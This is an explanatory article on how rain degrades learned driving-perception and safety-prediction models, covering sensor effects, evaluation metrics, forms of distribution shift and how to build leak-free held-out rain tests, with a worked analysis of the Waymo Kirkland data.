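# From clear weather to rain: how learned driving-safety models degrade, how the loss is measured, and what it means for deployment

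## What is a learned driving-safety model, and what is a distribution shift?

A learned driving-safety model is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes in data from a vehicle's sensors and produces an output on which the vehicle's safety depends. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The model learns from recorded examples labeled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Most of the recordings come from dry weather, so when the network runs in rain, its input differs from its training data. Researchers call this kind of difference a distribution shift.

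A learned driving-safety model can be a detector or a safety predictor. A detector finds road users in the sensor data and gives each one a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a box that marks its position, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A safety predictor outputs the probability that the vehicle is, or will stay, in a safe state. Most published measurements of the effect of rain concern detectors, and few concern safety predictors. The performance loss measured on a detector is not an estimate of the loss in a safety predictor.

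### From a camera frame to the brakes

A frame from a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a table of about 6.2 million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the process that leads from this table to the brakes into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera does the sensing. In the understanding stage, the detector turns the numbers into a short list of objects, which might have one entry: pedestrian, a box near the right kerb, confidence 0.62. If the system's threshold for keeping an entry is 0.5, this one stays on the list. A planner then predicts where the pedestrian may walk, compares the car's possible courses and chooses braking, and low-level controllers apply the brakes.

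If the score for the same pedestrian is 0.41 instead, the system discards the entry and the planner plans for an empty road. The car drives on, even though the planner and the brakes are working correctly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same chain of events with a stop sign, where the network misses the sign and the vehicle may not stop as a result.

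A wrong output does not always lead to danger. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Another sensor may detect a pedestrian the network missed, or the network may detect the pedestrian in the next frame. But Abrecht and colleagues warn that detections can appear and disappear between nearly identical consecutive frames, which makes it harder for other components to track objects over time.

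### Safety predictors

A safety predictor directly estimates the probability that a vehicle will be safe. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) gives the example of using an image to estimate the probability that a racing car will stay within the track's bounds for the next five seconds. Formally, the model takes the m most recent images and estimates P(φ(x) = 1 | images), where x is the car's true state k frames later and φ(x) is 1 if that state is safe and 0 if it is not. The model needs several images because a single one shows the car's position but not its speed or direction of motion. Some designs use a single network, while others first forecast the coming images, or a compressed version of them, and then estimate safety from the forecast.

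If the probability falls below a threshold, say 0.8, the car hands control to a human or switches to a simpler fallback controller.

A safety predictor's training labels record what happened k frames later, whereas a detector's can be boxes that people draw around pedestrians in any recording. The predictor therefore needs recordings with many cases in which things went wrong, which real traffic data rarely include. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, give this as a reason for using simulators and a small model car instead of a public driving data set. The scarcity of such cases probably also explains much of the shortage of rain measurements, since a test in rain would need many violations recorded in rain.

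### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Suppose a safety predictor runs on 1,000 short clips, of which 50 end in an unsafe state. It warns on 45 of those 50, and also on 38 of the 950 harmless clips. Its miss rate, the share of real hazards that it fails to report, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it reports as hazards, is 38 out of 950, or 4%. Changing the threshold for a warning lowers one rate but raises the other. A car that intervenes whenever the predicted probability of staying safe drops below 0.95 will miss fewer hazards than a car that waits for 0.8, but it will brake unnecessarily more often. Papers use different names for these rates. Mao and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive answer, so their "false positive rate" is the share of unsafe cases that the model labels safe, which is the miss rate here.

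For detectors the miss rate carries over directly, as the share of real road users that the detector fails to report. The false-alarm rate does not, because nobody can count the places in an image where there is no pedestrian. The usual substitute is precision, the share of reported boxes that are right. Mean average precision (mAP) combines misses and false detections over all thresholds into one score from 0 to 1. Take four real pedestrians and a detector that reports five boxes with these confidences:

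| Confidence | Box is | Pedestrians found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | right | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | wrong | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | right | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

In its simplest form, average precision is the average of the precision at each newly found pedestrian, with zero counted for the one the detector misses, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the same detector reaches 0.81 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.75.

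This score depends only on the order of the confidences. If all five fell by 0.2, the average precision would still be 0.69, but a car with its threshold at 0.5 would find two of the four pedestrians instead of three, and its miss rate would rise from 25% to 50%. A stable mAP in rain is therefore weak reassurance without the miss rate at the threshold the car uses. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that average scores usually give a distant object the same weight as a near one, although the near one matters more for safety.

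Calibration is about whether the stated probabilities are true to life. Suppose a predictor states 0.9 for 100 clips and 80 of them stay safe, a gap of 0.10. For another 100 clips it states 0.6 and 55 stay safe, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is the average gap, here 0.075. In the notation of Mao and colleagues, who sort n predictions into bins B_j of similar probability,

ECE = Σ_j (|B_j| / n) · |acc(B_j) − conf(B_j)|

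where conf is the mean stated probability in a bin and acc is the share of its cases that turned out safe. Neural networks tend to do badly on this measure straight out of training. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards with data kept aside for the purpose, but Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration gets worse again on data from outside the training distribution.

### Training, validation and test data

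Developers divide their recordings into parts. The training data determine the network's internal numbers. Developers use the validation data to make choices, such as which of several networks to keep or where to set the threshold, and the test data only to measure the finished model. Some projects add a fourth part for calibration. Mao and colleagues randomly divided the samples from their simulated racing car into 240,000 for training and 60,000 for each of the other three parts.

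Random assignment makes the test score an honest estimate of something specific. Write f for the network, x_i for an input, y_i for its right answer and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong output. The test score is then an average,

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

and it approximates the penalty to expect on new data from the same source. If every recording comes from a dry day, it approximates the penalty on dry days. Ten times as many test frames would give a more precise figure for dry days and still no information about rain.

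A test set that includes a little rain can still fail to show how badly a detector performs in rain. Suppose 3% of the road users in a random test set appear in rain, and the detector misses 25% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 5.6%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the detector misses one in four road users in rain.

A random split can also overstate how well the model performs in the conditions that it does cover. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one lands in the training data and the next in the test data, the test partly measures how well the model has memorised the training frames. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of how badly a good test score can mislead. A company trained a roadside detector with the help of images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images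 from that engine but was useless in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the network had learned to recognise that texture.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that an automated vehicle's maker designed it to handle. The usual definition, which Abrecht and colleagues quote in full, comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE. For example, an ODD might cover motorways at speeds up to 100 km/h, in rain up to 5 mm per hour.

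Such a statement describes where the vehicle may drive, not what the model can do. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the part of it that the model has adequately learned. That part is smaller, either because the developers collected too little data or because the model failed to learn something in the data during training. Under the limits above, the vehicle should not drive itself in rain of 8 mm per hour, which is outside the ODD, but it may do so in rain of 4 mm per hour, which is inside. If the training recordings were made in dry weather, the manufacturer is then allowing the vehicle to drive in conditions that the model has never learned, and a check against the ODD will not detect the problem.

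### Three forms of shift

Let p(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, which describes how often each combination occurs. A distribution shift exists whenever p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed this general definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), after finding half a dozen names in use for the same thing. The literature still divides shifts into three forms, as in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *Drift Happens* (2026).

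| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y given x) | Drops on the lens blur a pedestrian, who is still a pedestrian. |
| Label shift | p(y), the frequency of each answer | p(x given y) | Unsafe situations make up 10% of clips instead of 5%. |
| Concept shift | p(y given x), the right answer for an input | p(x) | A gap to the car ahead that is safe on a dry road is too short on a wet one, because braking takes longer. |

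When people talk about rain as a distribution shift, most have covariate shift in mind, and Hodge and colleagues list more rain or fog than the designers anticipated among its causes. The textbook remedy is to weight each training example by p_new(x) / p_train(x), so that examples resembling the new conditions count more. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns that this method fails if an input has zero probability in the training data, because its weight is then infinite. If all the training recordings are dry, a frame shot through a wet lens is such an input.

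Label shift, by contrast, changes only how often each class occurs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduce it with a pneumonia model that finds the disease in 0.1% of patients in the months after its August launch and in 5% in January. They prove that the model's behaviour on each class stays the same under such a shift. The predictor with the 10% miss rate and the 4% false-alarm rate would therefore keep both rates if hazards doubled from 5% to 10% of clips, but the share of its warnings that are real would rise from 54% to 71%. Its stated probabilities of staying safe would be too high, because it learned them when hazards were rarer.

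If a published result shows a higher miss rate in rain at a fixed threshold, a change in frequencies alone cannot be the reason. But precision and mAP can both fall simply because fewer pedestrians were out when the rain recordings were made, even if the number of false boxes per frame stayed the same.

Concept shift mostly concerns safety predictors. Rain barely changes a detector's correct answers, because a pedestrian should be labelled as one in any weather. But a gap that is safe on a dry road may be unsafe on a wet one, because the tyres have less grip. Whether this counts as concept shift in the strict sense depends on the model's input. If a camera image shows the sheen of a wet road, it differs from the dry-road image, and a model could in principle learn the difference. If the input is a set of lidar distances that are the same on both roads, identical inputs have different correct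 answers, and no model can tell from that input alone which road is wet.

Researchers use the names in the table less consistently than it suggests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input causes the answer. In recognition, the answer causes the input, since the pedestrian causes the pixels, so by their definitions a lens blurred by rain would be concept shift. Newer work mostly ignores this restriction. In 2012 they also set aside cases where the inputs and the right answers for them change together, which they considered rarer than the other forms and, for the time being, impossible to solve. This exclusion matters more in practice, because such cases are probably the norm for a safety predictor in a car that drives into a shower.

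## What does rain change for the model?

Rain changes a model's input through water in the air, on the sensor's cover and on the road. Researchers usually report its strength as a rain rate in millimetres per hour (mm/h). At 1 mm/h, one litre of water falls on each square metre in an hour. The rate describes only falling water, and drops can remain on a lens and puddles on a road long after the rate reaches zero.

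### Cameras

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it leaves a streak in the image. The streak's appearance depends on the exposure time, and *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) cites earlier work which found that the effect of rain on an image depends strongly on the camera's parameters. Two cars with different cameras can therefore feed quite different images to their detectors in the same shower. Distant drops are too small to show up individually, but together they scatter light much like thin fog, which lowers the contrast between a pedestrian and the background.

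Drops on the lens or windscreen can do more damage than streaks of falling rain. Each drop bends the light like a small, badly focused lens and blurs a patch of the image. It may cover that patch until a wiper or the airflow removes it, whereas a streak is gone in the next frame. In the *All Weather Perception* (2016) tests, the detector could not recognise pedestrians and cars through a wet camera lens, but the lidar could still operate with a wet cover.

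Wet roads also reflect light. *Inclement weather*, a blog post by the former robotaxi company Cruise, describes "phantom objects" that the company's software falsely detected in the car's path early on, some of them where large puddles reflected light from other objects. Headlight glare on wet asphalt could also cause false detections.

At short range, a detector may still work well despite these effects. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) drove a car towards fixed sensors from 20 m away, in an indoor hall at the CARISSMA test centre in Ingolstadt. They tested artificial rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and even the weaker rain made the images less sharp. Yet in daylight the confidence scores of a YOLOv5 detector stayed close to their dry level, and darkness lowered them far more than rain did.

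The picture is different at longer distances. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, recorded a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy on a test track in Virginia at distances of up to about 250 m. For each detector they estimated the greatest distance at which the output was still reliable. An output counts as good if the overlap between the predicted and the true box, multiplied by the confidence score, exceeds a threshold, and the distance counts as reliable if this happens with more than a chosen probability. They then averaged the distance over many combinations of threshold and probability. For the sedan in daylight the results were:

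| Detector | Clear | Rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | −45% |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | −7% |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | −28% |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | −7% |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | −29% |

The best detector in clear weather came third in rain, so the loss depends on the network as well as the rain, and a ranking from dry tests may not hold in wet weather. The figures are rough, though, as GLIP's distance for the pedestrian dummy rose from 27 m in clear weather to 35 m in rain, which suggests a lot of noise. The paper also gives the rain rate as 64 mm/h in its main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in its supplement, so readers can't calculate a loss per mm/h from these results.

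*Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (Cowan and Stowe, 2024) tested complete sensors on the same track, at average rain rates of 21 and 40 mm/h. At 40 mm/h, the long-range and short-range cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range. A third camera, with built-in vehicle detection, lost only 20%, and Cowan and Stowe suspect that its driving-specific detection model explains the smaller loss.

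### Lidar

A lidar calculates the distance to a surface from the time a laser pulse takes to return, and it records a point only if the echo is strong enough. Rain weakens the pulse on the way out and the echo on the way back. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, model this attenuation as

γ = k · r^α

where r is the rain rate, k is about 1.08 and α is 0.67 for lidar. Because α is below 1, attenuation grows more slowly than the rain: from 16 to 98 mm/h the rain increases about sixfold and the attenuation a little more than threefold. Even in dry air, the echo in their model weakens with the fourth power of the distance. An echo from far away is therefore barely above the sensor's threshold to begin with, and a small extra loss is enough to remove it. This is why rain shortens a lidar's range first and leaves nearby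 objects mostly intact.

Cowan and Stowe measured a loss of about 1% of lidar range for each mm/h of rain, with some variation between targets. At 40 mm/h, a lidar that reaches 80 m in dry weather would reach 48 m. This estimate assumes a linear loss based on two rain rates, which can't hold indefinitely because it would leave no range at 100 mm/h.

Raindrops also reflect lidar pulses back to the sensor. In dry air, the nearest point that Sezgin and colleagues' lidar recorded was normally on the ground, at a distance set by the sensor's height. In rain, the nearest points were much closer because the pulses hit drops in front of the sensor. The resulting point cloud has false points near the car and missing points farther away.

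Some laser pulses get through the rain but don't return to the sensor because wet surfaces reflect them away. A dry road is rough at the scale of the laser's wavelength and scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor, but a film of water reflects most of it forwards, away from the car. In the hall at CARISSMA, the number of ground points ahead of the lidar fell from about 14,000 in the dry to about 8,000 in rain, which Sezgin and colleagues attribute to puddles. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) identifies wet ground as the main cause of lost road points in its bad-weather recordings, with the loss depending on water depth. *All Weather Perception* reports that wet vehicles also return fewer points.

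The pulse that bounces off the wet road may also hit something else, such as a bumper, and return by the same route. The lidar calculates position only from the pulse's original direction and travel time, so it places the point straight along that direction, below the road. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) describes the general case, in which a pulse that has bounced three times is treated as if it had bounced once, producing a false point behind the mirror-like surface. In the tests for *All Weather Perception*, such points led the software to estimate the ground below its true level. Any object height measured from that estimate is then wrong too.

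### Radar

Radar does the same with radio waves, and it measures speed directly from the shift in the waves' frequency. Engineers often describe it as the sensor that rain hardly affects. *Sensing in the rain*, an early blog post by the robotaxi company Waymo, claims that its radars have "no problem" with raindrops and exhaust clouds.

Measured results are less favourable to radar. In the attenuation formula of Weihmayr and colleagues, k is about 1.13 and α is 0.72 for a 77 GHz car radar, so rain weakens its signal slightly more than a lidar's. Cowan and Stowe found that radars lost about 20% of their range for vehicles at 40 mm/h, which is still half the lidar loss at the same rate. They lost more for the pedestrian dummy, probably because a person returns a weaker signal than a car. Attenuation alone would not favour radar, so its advantage probably comes from the other effects, such as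 drops scattering the lidar's light and wet surfaces deflecting its pulses.

Raindrops do appear in radar data. Sezgin and colleagues recorded echoes from rain out to about 5 m at 16 mm/h and about 11 m at 98 mm/h. At 98 mm/h, Weihmayr and colleagues counted more radar points than expected on their pedestrian dummy at distances up to 15 m, and they attribute the surplus to the rain. This happened even though their radar kept only points that recurred over several frames. Judging the radar by point count alone would therefore suggest that heavy rain improves it. Water on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, may weaken the signal further.

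Radar's main limitation is its low resolution, which affects it in any weather. Weihmayr and colleagues required ten recurring points before they counted the dummy as detected by lidar, but only one for radar. One point shows that something is there and how fast it is moving towards the car, but it gives no outline that a network could use to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. A car that relies on radar when its other sensors degrade can therefore still detect objects over much of its usual range, but in less detail.

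### Spray

Spray from other vehicles can be worse than the rain. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) lists four ways a tyre moves standing water: it pushes a bow wave ahead, pushes a side wave outwards, carries a film of water on its rubber, and picks up water in its tread and throws it off behind. The amount of spray depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water. That depth depends on the road's texture, slope and drainage distance as well as the rain rate, so two roads in the same rain can produce very different amounts of spray.

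*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) recorded how spray from an overtaking car affects cameras and lidar. Droplets in the air and water on the windscreen reduced the contrast of the camera images. The camera detector placed small false boxes around the other car's rear lights and sometimes missed the car completely, mostly at night. The lidar detector reported nonexistent objects inside the spray, and it missed the car when water blocked one of the lidars.

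### How altered data become wrong outputs

A detector misses an object when too little of the object's usual pattern remains. The number of lidar points on a pedestrian falls roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose a pedestrian gets 200 points at 20 m, 50 at 40 m and 12 at 80 m, and the detector needs at least ten. If rain removes 40% of the points, 120, 30 and 7 remain, and the detector misses only the pedestrian at 80 m. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, deleted lidar points at random to imitate bad weather and found the same effect, with severe losses at long range. With 90% of the points deleted, a lidar-only detector missed almost everything. Real rain removes more points from wet roads and distant objects, and it also adds false points, so their experiment shows only the effect of having fewer points.

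Rain can also make the model detect phantom objects, because water sometimes produces patterns that resemble road users. In lidar data, the spray behind a lorry is a dense group of points about as wide as a vehicle, moving at traffic speed. A tail light reflected in a puddle has the colour and shape of a real one. The obvious remedies can remove real pedestrians. A higher confidence threshold discards those the model detects with low confidence, and a filter that deletes isolated lidar points to remove raindrops may delete a distant pedestrian who appears as only a few such points.

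Late detections can end in collisions. *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested four popular cars with automatic emergency braking in simulated rain. The cars collided in 17% of the runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% of those at 35 mph (56 km/h), according to *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021). Collision rates alone don't show whether a car detected the obstacle too late or needed too much distance to stop, and either is possible on a wet road.

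### Rain also changes the right answer

Braking turns a car's kinetic energy, ½mv², into heat. On a level road the friction force is at most μmg, where μ describes the grip between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the energy equal to force times distance gives the shortest possible braking distance,

d = v² / (2μg)

The car's mass cancels out. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative friction coefficients of 0.7 for a dry road and 0.4 for a wet one, the braking distance d is about 29 m dry and 51 m wet. If a stationary car is 40 m ahead, the driver or the software can take half a second to react and still stop in time on the dry road. On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h even if it brakes at once.

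In dry recordings, a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s almost always ends safely, so a safety predictor trained only on them assigns that situation a high probability of staying safe. In rain, it outputs the same high probability even if its sensors are perfect, with no drops on the lens and every distance correct to the centimetre. The true probability is lower in rain, and this change in the right answer for the same accurate input is called concept shift.

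Cleaning up the input may therefore not help such a predictor and could even harm it. Software that removes rain from an image makes the image look more like the training data, but if it also removes the road's sheen, it deletes the only visible evidence that braking will take longer. Missing lidar points also indicate water on the road, but a model trained only on dry roads would not have learned what they mean for braking.

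The correct prediction also depends on how the car drives. In rain, Cruise's cars accelerated and braked more gently, kept to lower top speeds and left larger gaps. In the example above, with the same half-second reaction time, slowing from 72 to 57 km/h would make the 40 m gap just sufficient on the wet road. The same image can therefore precede a safe outcome if the controller is cautious and a collision if it drives as if the road were dry, so a predictor trained with one controller may be wrong about the other.

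Rain also reduces the safety margin by shortening the lidar's range and lengthening the car's stopping distance at the same time. In dry conditions, the lidar with a range of 80 m leaves a margin of 51 m, because the car needs 29 m to stop. At 40 mm/h of rain, the lidar's range falls to 48 m and the car needs 51 m to stop, 3 m more than the lidar can cover.

### Four conditions under one label

The single word "rain" covers at least four conditions, which affect the sensors and the tyres differently.

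| Condition | Rain rate | Sensor data | Grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | Low | Drops on the lens, slightly lower contrast and range | Lower once the surface is wet |
| Heavy rain | High | Streaks, echoes from drops, much shorter range | Lower, and falling as the water film deepens |
| Wet road after rain | Zero | Clear air, but reflections, lost road points and spray from traffic | Lower |
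| Standing water | Any, including zero | Mirror images, heavy spray, no view of the road surface | Tyres may lose contact with the road |

After the rain stops, a detector may do well on the wet road because the air is clear, but a safety predictor trained on dry roads fails there for the reason just given. In standing water, the tyres can float at speed, so a fixed friction coefficient μ no longer describes the car's grip.

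Researchers do not agree on where light rain ends. Sezgin and colleagues call 16 mm/h light, while Weihmayr and colleagues, who worked at the same test centre and shared an author with them, call it heavy. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025), a data set of lidar and radar recordings in artificial rain, uses light, medium and heavy for 10, 25 and 50 mm/h. Natural rain is mostly weaker than test rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 one-minute samples, collected over a year by an instrument in Zhengzhou, China, with rates from 0 to 20 mm/h. Losses measured at 98 mm/h are useful for finding where a sensor fails, but they are poor estimates of the loss on an ordinary wet day.

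The stated rain rate may also be inaccurate. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at CARISSMA's outdoor track, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In their own facility, average rates along parallel paths through an area 2.4 m wide ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h under one setting, and the spray nozzles produced more small, slow drops than real rain does. Lidars tested for *LIBRE* (2020) recorded "rain pillars", false columns of points, in artificial rain. Differences like these may explain why lidar studies contradict each other. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, the number of points on the target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, apparently because that setting used different nozzles. In another, the number of points hardly depended on the rain rate, although the echoes became weaker.

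A rain rate does not measure how wet the road is after rain stops. SemanticSpray is a set of lidar recordings with three levels of water on the road and spray from moving vehicles. No rain is falling in any of its scenes, but Raisuddin and colleagues list its weather as "Rain" in the table that compares it with their own data.

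## How is a held-out rain test built?

A held-out rain test runs one trained model on two test sets, one recorded in clear weather and one in rain, and compares the scores. The difference measures the effect of unfamiliar rain only if the model was not trained on rain and the two sets differ in little besides the weather. Developers can keep rain out of the training data by carefully tracking which recordings contain it. Finding two sets of recordings that differ only in the weather is much harder, because developers cannot arrange for rain on a particular street, at a particular hour, with a particular amount of traffic.

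### The procedure

A developer who wants to measure the loss would proceed as follows:

1. Group the frames by sequence, meaning one continuous recording, and assign each sequence as a whole to one part of the data.
2. Remove all rain from the training data and from the data used for choices, such as which network to keep, when to stop training and where to set the threshold.
3. Set aside a clear test set and a rain test set, and leave both untouched until the model is finished.
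4. Freeze the network, its calibration, its thresholds and any filters.
5. Run the frozen system on both test sets and report both scores.

Removing rainy driving footage from the training data may not remove every image of rain. Many networks are first trained on large collections of general photographs, some of which may show rain. Many developers also add artificial rain to training images to make a network more robust. If a network has been trained on rain in either way, the test no longer measures how it performs when rain is new to it.

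Weather labels are also crude. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public set of camera, lidar and radar recordings, and counted a scene as rain if its text description contained the word "rain". This label does not show how heavy the rain was or separate falling rain from a wet road, and some of the "clear" scenes may show roads still wet from earlier rain. A developer who uses such a label to remove rain from training data can therefore leave wet roads in it.

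Patel and Jung's study also shows why the thresholds must stay frozen. Their detector consisted of four separately trained networks and rejected a detection if the networks' average confidence was too low. They used 10% of the frames to set a list of candidate thresholds, 45% to choose one and 45% to test it. They chose the threshold in clear weather, aiming to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 10%. With that threshold, the share was about 9% on clear test frames and about 17% on rain frames. If they had chosen a new threshold on rain data, they could have lowered that share by rejecting more detections, and the results would not have shown the problem. A car can only switch thresholds in this way if it can recognise rain and already has a second threshold.

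### How leaks distort the result

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model, or the people who tune it, before the test. The most common cause in driving data is splitting frames at random, which puts nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test data. If developers randomly assign 80% of all frames to the training data, a test frame from the middle of a recording has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours there. Patel and Jung point out that ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, lists such near-identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

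In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found this mistake in Woodscape, a set of images from cameras with dirt or water on the lens. Its 5,000 public images mostly come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split put frames from the same run in both the training and test folders. Beránek and colleagues split the data again by sequence, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They ran their experiments only on the new split, so their results do not show how much the leak had raised earlier scores.

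K-Radar, a data set with radar, lidar and camera recordings from several kinds of weather, has a similar weakness. According to *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026), K-Radar's official split puts pieces of the same sequence into both the training and the test data. The paper adds a split that keeps each sequence whole but still uses the official one for its main comparison, presumably because earlier detectors have scores on it.

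Patel and Jung found slight evidence of the effect. They chose a threshold in one condition, then checked whether it exceeded its limit on new data from the same condition. It did in none of 112 cases with a random split by frame, and in 5 of 113 with a split by whole sequence. Both results are within the error rate that their method allows, so the difference proves little, but leakage would cause a difference in this direction.

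Assigning whole drives or whole days to one part of the data is safer than splitting by sequence. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, and its publishers cut several scenes from one longer drive, so those scenes share the vehicle, the day and the weather. If one is in the training data and another in the test data, the model has already been trained on images with that day's light and perhaps the same smear on the lens.

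Leaks can make the loss in rain look larger as well as smaller. Suppose a detector tested without leaks scores 0.60 in clear weather and 0.50 in rain, a relative drop of 17%. If the clear test frames come from the same sequences as the training frames, the clear score might rise to 0.70. The rain score stays at 0.50 because the training data contain no rain sequences, so the relative drop becomes 29%. Readers would attribute the whole drop to rain, when part of it comes from the detector having memorised the streets in the clear test frames.

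| Mistake | What it changes | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rain remains in the training data | The model has learned some rain | Too small |
| Developers choose the network by its rain score | The choice favours networks that suit these rain recordings | Too small |
| Random split of clear frames | The clear score is too high | Too large |
| Developers choose the network on the clear test set | The clear score is too high | Too large |
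| New threshold for the rain test | The errors at the car's real threshold stay hidden | Usually too small |

### Why two test sets need a control group

The simplest design compares clear and rain frames within one data set, using its weather labels. The sensors and labelling rules stay the same, but the streets, traffic and light can all be confounders, meaning things other than rain that differ between the two test sets. To compare only daylight frames, Patel and Jung excluded 602 night frames from their nuScenes comparison, leaving 4,449 clear and 968 rain frames. They could not match locations and traffic, and they do not claim that rain caused the changes they measured. The rain frames also come from only 24 scenes, so a few unusual streets could affect the result.

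Researchers sometimes edit the rain set as well. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares clear and rainy images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. The researchers removed by hand the rainy images where the weather was barely visible and kept those with streaks, poor visibility or water on the windscreen. This makes the contrast clearer, but the result applies to obvious rain and probably overstates the loss on an average wet day. The researchers also warn that natural weather shift is hard to separate from scene content and recording conditions.

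Testing on a second data set adds more confounders. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tests them on ACDC, a separate set of images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. This is realistic, since a car maker also trains in one place and sells cars in another. But the cameras and roads change along with the weather, so the drop in score can't be attributed to rain alone. Patel and Jung therefore use a change of data set only as an experimental control, not as a test of a driving condition.

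If the rain recordings come from a new city, the tester also needs dry recordings from that city as a control. The tester can then estimate how much of the loss comes from the city by comparing the model's score on these recordings with its score on dry recordings from the original city.

### The Waymo comparison of 2021

*SPG* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) contains an early and unusually clear example of a held-out rain test. Waymo had published two sets of lidar recordings. The larger, the Open Dataset, came mainly from California and Arizona, and 99.4% of its frames were from dry weather. The smaller came from Kirkland, Washington, and 98% of its frames were from rain. The researchers trained PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on the training part of the Open Dataset, then tested it on three sets. They scored its detection of vehicles by average precision, on a scale of 0 to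 100.

| Test set | Rainy frames | Missing lidar points per frame | Lidar points per vehicle | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Dataset | 0.5% | 23,000 | 306 | 56.54 |
| Kirkland, dry | 0% | 25,100 | 304 | 55.98 |
| Kirkland, rainy | 100% | 42,800 | 222 | 34.74 |

Without the dry Kirkland frames, the study would have shown a loss of 21.8 points between two places with different weather. Trees, parked cars, street widths or the sizes of local vehicles could have caused it. The researchers did check vehicle sizes and found no significant difference. The control group splits the loss into a part for the place and a part for the weather:

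56.54 − 34.74 = (56.54 − 55.98) + (55.98 − 34.74) = 0.56 + 21.24

About 97% of the loss therefore appears between dry and rainy Kirkland, and moving to Kirkland in dry weather accounts for almost none of it. The lidar data are consistent with rain causing the loss, since vehicles in the rainy set received about 27% fewer points than vehicles in either dry set.

A comparison by distance also supports this. Xu and colleagues counted the points per vehicle at different ranges in four sets of frames: the Open Dataset, dry Kirkland, rainy Kirkland training, and rainy Kirkland validation. The two dry sets had similar counts at all ranges, although they came from different places. The two rainy sets also had similar counts, far lower than those of the dry sets. The low counts are therefore not peculiar to the streets in the validation part.

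The dry Kirkland frames come from the Kirkland training set, and the rainy test frames come from its validation set. The detector never trained on any Kirkland data, so this causes no leak. But the two groups are different recordings, so they may also differ in streets, traffic or time of day.

The control group is also small. About 2% of the 19,730 frames in the two parts of the Kirkland set are dry, which is roughly 400 frames, or two average recordings. With so little data, the close match between 56.54 and 55.98 may be partly luck. Elsewhere in the paper, the same detector scores 57.27 on the Open Dataset and 34.65 in rainy Kirkland, so the paper's two scores for the Open Dataset differ by more than the supposed effect of location.

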